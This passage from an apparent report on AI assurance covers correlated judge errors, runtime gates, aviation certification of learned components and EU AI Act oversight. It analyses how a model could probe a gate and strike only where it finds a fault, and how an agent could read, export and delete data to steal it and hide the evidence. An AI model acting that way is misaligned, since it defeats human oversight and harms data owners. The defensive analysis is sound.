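Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, measured this for pairs of language models that judged the same statements. If two models accept false statements at rates $p_1$ and $p_2$, and their errors have correlation $\rho$, both accept the same false statement with probability

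$p_1 p_2 + \rho\sqrt{p_1(1-p_1)\,p_2(1-p_2)}$

If the two models have error rates of 10 and 5 percent, they are both wrong in 0.5 percent of cases when their errors are independent, and in 5 percent when the weaker model shares all of the better model's errors. At a correlation of 0.25, which was found for the models' text answers, both are wrong in about 2.1 percent of cases, about four times the rate for independent errors.

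Choosing a judge from a different model family helped only slightly, if at all. When Gorbett and colleagues read the models' verdicts from their internal activations, models from different families had less correlated errors than models from the same family (0.26 against 0.36 by one method). But the share of false statements that both models accepted fell only from 9.8 to 8.9 percent by that method, and rose from 8.4 to 8.9 percent by another. The models' accuracy mattered about as much as the correlation between their errors. These models judged fixed statements, and errors may be more correlated when one model judges another's output.

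More capable models may make the problem worse. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) found that models' errors become more similar as their capabilities increase. A better judge will still miss fewer violations, but the agent may also get a larger share of those wrong.

### A model that looks for the gate's faults

The second step of the proof assumes that an imperfect gate fails whenever the model does, so the proof still holds for a model that aims every harmful action at the gate's weak point.

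Such a model can invalidate the third step. If it can probe the gate, and proposes a harmful action only when it finds a fault, then whether the model fails depends on whether the gate is imperfect. Evaluators who test it behind a sound gate might see no failures in 30,000 trials, conclude that $p_A$ is below 0.0001, and calculate a bound of one in 10 million. If one gate in 1,000 has a fault that the model can find, the true probability is one in 1,000.

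The bound of $p_B$ alone remains, and it needs no independence and no claim about the model. It does require that every effect passes through the gate and that the model cannot alter the gate. The estimate of $p_B$ must also account for faults that only a determined attacker would find, and testing on random demands is poor evidence about those. Littlewood and Rushby consider values between 0.01 and 0.0001 credible for simple, thoroughly analysed software. A small payment gate might qualify, but the claim would not be credible for a whole operating system and network. If $p_B$ is close to 1, the argument has to rely on evidence about the model, which may be misleading in the way described above if the model looks for faults.

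### Almost perfect gates

Perfection is also hard to support by testing, because a gate that never fails and one that fails once in a billion demands will both pass any realistic test. Zhao and colleagues therefore call a component quasi-perfect if its failure rate is at most some tiny number $\varepsilon$. With $p_B$ now the probability that the gate is not quasi-perfect, the bound becomes

$\varepsilon(1-p_B) + p_A\,p_B$

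The first term covers failures of a quasi-perfect gate. If $\varepsilon$ is one in 10 million, the earlier bound of 0.00001 rises by only 1 percent.

The right value of $\varepsilon$ depends on how many times the gate will have to work. A reactor protection system might face two demands a year for 50 years. To have a 99 percent chance of handling all 100 without a failure, it needs an $\varepsilon$ of about one in 10,000. A payment gate that faces a million demands needs an $\varepsilon$ of about one in 100 million for the same chance.

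Tests can raise confidence in quasi-perfection, though slowly. In one illustrative calculation by Zhao and colleagues, with $\varepsilon$ at one in a million, the chance that a component falls short was at most 10 percent after one clean test, 4.7 percent after 1,000 and 2.5 percent after 100,000. After 10 million, the limit was about one in a million.

This extension suits reactors better than agents under attack, because $\varepsilon$ is an average over ordinary demands.

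### Needless interventions

A gate can also cause harm by intervening when nothing is wrong. In 1997, the pilots of American Airlines Flight 903 were trying to recover from a series of stalls when a monitor detected the aircraft rolling at more than 40 degrees per second. The readings were correct, but the monitor's designers had considered such values implausible and had designed it to respond to them as a connection fault, by triggering a reset. The monitor worked as specified, and the reset temporarily blanked the cockpit displays while the pilots were still trying to recover.

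Littlewood and Rushby therefore give a monitor a second probability of imperfection, for needless interventions. They suggest that this probability may have to be as low as one in a million if needless interventions are dangerous. If tests show that even an imperfect monitor would intervene needlessly at a rate of no more than about 0.001, a probability of about 0.001 may be enough. A much weaker claim will do where a false alarm only prompts the pilots to run through a checklist.

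A gate's value also depends on the model because the gate sometimes blocks harmless actions. Suppose one proposed payment in 10,000 is harmful and would cost 10,000 euros, while each needless block costs 50 euros. A gate that stops every harmful payment saves an average of one euro per payment, so it is worth having only if it needlessly blocks fewer than about 2 percent of payments. If the model becomes ten times more reliable, that limit falls to about 0.2 percent.

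## What do certifiers and regulators ask for?

Someone with evidence about a gate, a model or both still has to persuade an authority to accept it. Two routes to acceptance are emerging in aviation. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) and an international standards group are working out what evidence a maker should provide about a learned component. ASTM International, a standards organisation, has published a standard for controlling such a component with a monitor and a backup instead of assuring the component itself.

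On both routes, engineers first assess how much harm a failure could do. They give each function a design assurance level from A, where a failure could be catastrophic, to E, where it would not affect safety. Levels closer to A require more evidence.

### Why nobody can trace a requirement to a weight

Engineers who write conventional flight software break requirements into smaller ones until they can match each one to particular lines of code. If the software has to warn the pilot below 500 feet, an assessor can find the line that compares the altitude with 500 and the test for that line. The assessor can also question any line that serves no requirement. Engineers also measure structural coverage, the share of the code that their tests run, because untested code may do something nobody intended.

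Neither tracing requirements to code nor measuring test coverage works for a neural network. A network that recognises runways may have millions of weights, and no engineer can point to the ones that implement a given requirement. *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification* (Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer) explains that assessors learn almost nothing from coverage, because every input uses every neuron to some degree and a single test can therefore reach 100 percent. Engineers can still trace the code that multiplies inputs by weights, but this shows only that the computer runs the network correctly, not that the network recognises runways.

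### Evidence about the learned component

EASA's concept paper Issue 02 (2024) replaces this tracing with "learning assurance". The maker first defines the operational design domain, the conditions in which the component has to work. For runway recognition, these might include distance, visibility and the angle of the sun. According to *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm*, a 2026 blog post about the opening chapters of the next issue, EASA now calls this description a "proxy" for traceability. Engineers can show that an output arose in conditions the component was built for, even though they can't trace it to a rule.

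The maker then has to provide several kinds of evidence:

- **Data.** The examples have to cover the operational design domain, and their labels have to be accurate. The maker keeps the test examples separate from those used in training. Ten thousand perfectly labelled photographs of sunny runways would not do for a system that has to land in fog.
- **Generalisation.** The maker has to put a numerical bound on the model's performance on new inputs, and then check it against the test data.
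- **Robustness.** The model has to give stable outputs across the whole domain and perform acceptably in adverse conditions.
- **Implementation.** Developers usually train a model on large computers and then convert it to run on a small one in the aircraft. They have to show that the conversion has not changed its behaviour for the worse.

If a model misclassifies 100 of 10,000 independent test images, a generalisation bound puts its true error rate below about 1.2 percent, with 95 percent confidence. The bound covers only images from the same conditions as the test set. It is also far from the standard of one catastrophic failure in a billion flight hours, although one misread image need not cause a failure.

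Network verifiers can supply some of the robustness evidence, and Bezzecchi and colleagues list formal analysis among the methods that may become acceptable. But EASA asks for stability across the whole domain, and most robustness proofs for image networks cover only very small changes to a single image.

This route still includes monitors. Issue 02 also calls for makers to build systems that can check whether inputs are within the specified range and outputs are within the expected performance.

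In one small American example, Collins Aerospace built a neural network that recommends a cruising altitude, replacing an algorithm that needed much more computing. The company chose a function at level D, where the pilot decides whether to follow the advice. It gave the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) a description of the network and its operating conditions, an account of the training data and process, and test results. The FAA agreed on how this evidence could meet its existing rules. Bezzecchi and colleagues, one of whom works for Collins, report that the FAA did not relax its requirements even though the network was only one part of a larger program.

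### Where the drafts stand

None of the European texts yet gives makers a settled set of rules. Issue 02 is only guidance. In it, EASA says it will not at first accept any learned component that contains level A or B items, because it has little operational experience and there are no accepted methods for meeting some of the hardest objectives at those levels.

EASA (2026) lists two later documents in a paper for a conference of aviation directors. On 10 November 2025, the agency published NPA 2025-07, a proposal for detailed specifications on trustworthy AI. Avionics and Testing Innovations' *EASA’s first regulatory proposal on Artificial Intelligence for Aviation is now open* reported that a second proposal would follow in 2026 to apply the framework to each area of aviation.

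On 3 June 2026, EASA published Proposed Issue 03 of the concept paper. It adds reinforcement learning, symbolic AI and "advanced automation", in which a person supervises remotely or not at all. EASA accepted comments until 12 August.

The standards group is writing a single document, numbered ED-324 in Europe and ARP6983 in the United States. It has to satisfy both EASA and the FAA, which have different priorities. Bezzecchi and colleagues report that the FAA is concerned about the draft's emphasis on how developers build a model. The FAA wants more evidence about the finished model, such as its expected error, its sensitivity to small changes in the input, and whether the data cover every valid input.

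SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), a presentation to the FAA, describes a first edition limited to models that developers train on labelled examples and then freeze. The edition covers aircraft up to level C and air traffic software up to one level higher than Issue 02 allows. The first American ballot drew about 1,800 comments, and the group then planned to publish in June 2026. EUROCAE's *Artificial Intelligence*, the working group's page, still lists the document as a draft, with a target date of 31 December 2026.

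### Run-time assurance as an alternative

ASTM F3269-21, *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Behavior of Aircraft Systems* (2021), offers run-time assurance "as an alternative to design-time assurance" for functions that engineers cannot certify in the usual way, such as a neural network or a car part whose maker won't release the source code. ASTM's committee wrote the standard mainly for unmanned aircraft but expects that some of it may suit crewed ones.

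The standard calls the unassured part the complex function and surrounds it with four components:

1. The **input manager** checks incoming data for errors and consistency, and passes on only data that the other components can trust.
2. The **safety monitor** watches the aircraft, the complex function or both, and decides which source should be in control.
3. The **switch** connects that source to the aircraft.
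4. The **recovery function** keeps the aircraft in a safe state after a switch.

All four components must be assured, which ASTM defines as having enough evidence that they meet an acceptable level of rigour. The safety assessment sets that level. Nagarajan, Kannan and colleagues, who helped to draft the standard, explain in *ASTM F3269* that the components need the level the complex function would otherwise have needed. If an autopilot would have needed level A, the four components around it need level A instead. Engineers then do the demanding work on those components, which they can keep much simpler than the autopilot.

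The maker also has to show that, in every condition in which the complex function will operate, a monitor can detect its misbehaviour and a recovery function can keep the aircraft safe. If either is missing, the maker has to build it or prohibit flight in that condition. For example, a drone whose only recovery function is to land straight down can't recover safely over a lake, so it must avoid lakes or get another recovery function.

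The monitor must not rely directly on unassured data. This rule would be a problem for Synergistic Simplex, the driving design whose monitor takes lane boundaries from a neural network. Its designers would have to find a way for the input manager to check those boundaries first.

A person can serve as the recovery function. In one of the standard's examples, a learning autopilot has an automatic backup, and the pilot can also disengage the autopilot or take the controls. In another, from the German Aerospace Center, a cargo drone has to stay over unpopulated land, and the system ends the flight if the drone crosses the boundary. This may destroy the drone, but it keeps people on the ground out of danger.

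### How much credit does a monitor earn?

In Issue 02, EASA accepts that makers of some systems won't be able to meet every objective for learning assurance and for explaining the model's outputs. EASA lets them cover the remaining risk with other measures. Its main example is a monitor that watches the AI component's output, disables the component when necessary and hands over to a traditional backup.

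EASA sets no figure for how much evidence a monitor can replace, saying only that the measures should match the remaining risk. It does not allow a monitor to make up for gaps in the safety assessment, the security work or the ethics assessment, and it does not allow engineers to lower the assurance level of anything inside the learned component.

ASTM's standard allows a learned autopilot whose function is at level A to remain unassured if the components around it meet level A. Under Issue 02, however, EASA would at first reject an autopilot that contained level A items, with or without a monitor.

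The maker might argue that an independent monitor and backup make the aircraft safe enough, so the autopilot needs only level C. Issue 02 seems to allow this, because engineers choose the system's architecture before they assign the levels. The maker would still have to provide learning assurance for level C, whereas ASTM's standard doesn't require any.

Proposed Issue 03 introduces a different kind of credit. *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm* (2026) reports that EASA may lower the required level by one step if a system demonstrably makes flying safer overall. This would not apply to the most catastrophic failures, and an EASA board would decide each case. A monitor could help a maker demonstrate the benefit, but having one would not by itself qualify the system for the reduction. For aircraft with no human supervisor, the draft also describes something closer to a gate, an independent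 "operational oversight system" that would do the supervisor's job.

EASA is less strict about AI tools that companies use in their own work. It told the 2026 conference that a tool may not need qualification if someone fully and independently verifies its output. Proof-carrying code relies on the same principle.

### The EU's AI Act

The EU's AI Act sets its strictest general requirements for "high-risk" uses, which include screening or ranking job applicants, judging creditworthiness, and safety functions in many regulated products. The payment assistant would probably not count as high-risk. For aircraft, Article 108 of the Act passes the requirements on through aviation law, and EASA wrote NPA 2025-07 in response.

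A runtime gate alone cannot meet the EU AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems. Article 10 requires training data that are relevant, sufficiently representative and, as far as possible, free of errors. Developers must therefore show evidence of how they made the model, which controls on its actions cannot provide.

Other requirements concern the whole system. Article 9 requires the provider to manage risks throughout the system's life, and Article 12 requires automatic logs. Article 15 requires appropriate accuracy, robustness and security, and lists backup and fail-safe plans as one way to achieve robustness. A gate or a recovery function could therefore help a system meet Article 15.

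Article 14 requires a design that lets people oversee the system effectively while it is in use. They must be able to understand its limits, interpret its output, override it, stop it, and stay aware of the tendency to rely on it too much. The last point matters because Anthropic's experiment with paid testers suggests that approval prompts alone may not amount to effective oversight.

*Article 14 at runtime*, a post on a European Commission forum, argues that effective oversight of an agent requires a recorded decision on every consequential action. An agent with permission to read, export and delete data could steal the data and remove the evidence by doing all three in sequence, even if each call looked harmless in a test before release. The post recommends that a gate allow, deny or refer each action to a person, and keep a log that reveals tampering.

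One commenter, Remy Wehrung, replies that the first question is why anyone gave the agent all three permissions. Wehrung also warns that an oversight tool nobody can inspect only moves the problem. Both objections are fair, and the post promotes an oversight tool. The Act does not require a decision on every action, and even according to the post, it prescribes no technical architecture. Still, an overseer who sees only a monthly summary cannot stop a transfer, so for fast agents, some control over individual actions is probably the most practical way to comply.

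The EU AI Act, as adopted in 2024, set most high-risk requirements to apply from 2 August 2026, or from 2 August 2027 for AI in products that already have their own EU safety laws. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed amending the Act and the EU's main aviation law. The proposal would delay the high-risk requirements until supporting standards are ready, but no later than December 2027 for uses listed in the Act and August 2028 for regulated products. A provider therefore has to check the Act's current text before relying on the original dates.

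### What has to be redone after a change

Developers update models often, so the effort of renewing the evidence can matter as much as the effort of producing it. A maker who relies on evidence about the model has to work out which parts of that evidence a change affects. Bezzecchi and colleagues say that even moving an unchanged model to a different computer requires this analysis, and that the earlier approval does not carry over automatically. Retraining normally affects much more of the evidence, because every weight may change.

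Run-time assurance has a clear advantage when a maker upgrades a complex function, such as an autopilot, after certification. ASTM revised its standard partly so that these upgrades would need as little new approval as possible. If the monitor and recovery function were designed for anything the old autopilot might do, they should also contain the new one. The maker has to repeat the coverage analysis if the new autopilot will fly faster or in new places. It should also check how often the monitor intervenes, since an aircraft that keeps switching to its backup may be safe but useless.

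Policy changes affect the gate most. If an authority moves the boundary of a drone's permitted area, the maker has to recalculate when the monitor must act and confirm that the recovery function still works there. Raising the payment assistant's cap from 1,000 to 2,000 euros is much easier. A proof that the gate enforces any cap still holds, but someone has to decide whether the new cap is wise. If the gate uses a judge, a new rule requires new labelled examples and a new threshold. A new agent may require them too, because its violations may look different from the old agent's.

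The AI Act requires a new assessment after a "substantial modification", which is a change that the provider did not plan for in the original assessment and that affects compliance or alters the system's intended purpose. The test applies to the system as a whole, so a change to either the model or the gate can count. For most of the listed uses, providers carry out the assessment themselves, but some systems need an independent body to do it.

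| Claim | Main evidence | Who accepts it | If the model changes | If the policy changes |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A learned component works in its stated conditions | Data, generalisation and robustness | EASA or the FAA, case by case for now | Repeat everything the change affects | Collect new data and retest if the requirements or conditions change |
| An aircraft stays within safe limits whatever the complex function does | Four assured components and full coverage | An aviation authority that agrees to the use of ASTM's standard | Recheck coverage if the aircraft will fly in new conditions | Recalculate limits and thresholds, and recheck recovery |
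| A high-risk system meets the AI Act | Risk management, data, logs, accuracy and human oversight | The provider or an independent body, depending on the use | Reassess after a substantial modification | Reassess after a substantial modification |
| The payment assistant never exceeds its cap | Proof of the gate, and evidence that nothing bypasses it | Whoever deploys the assistant | Recheck that the new model cannot bypass the gate | Review the new cap, and redo the proof if it covered only the old one |
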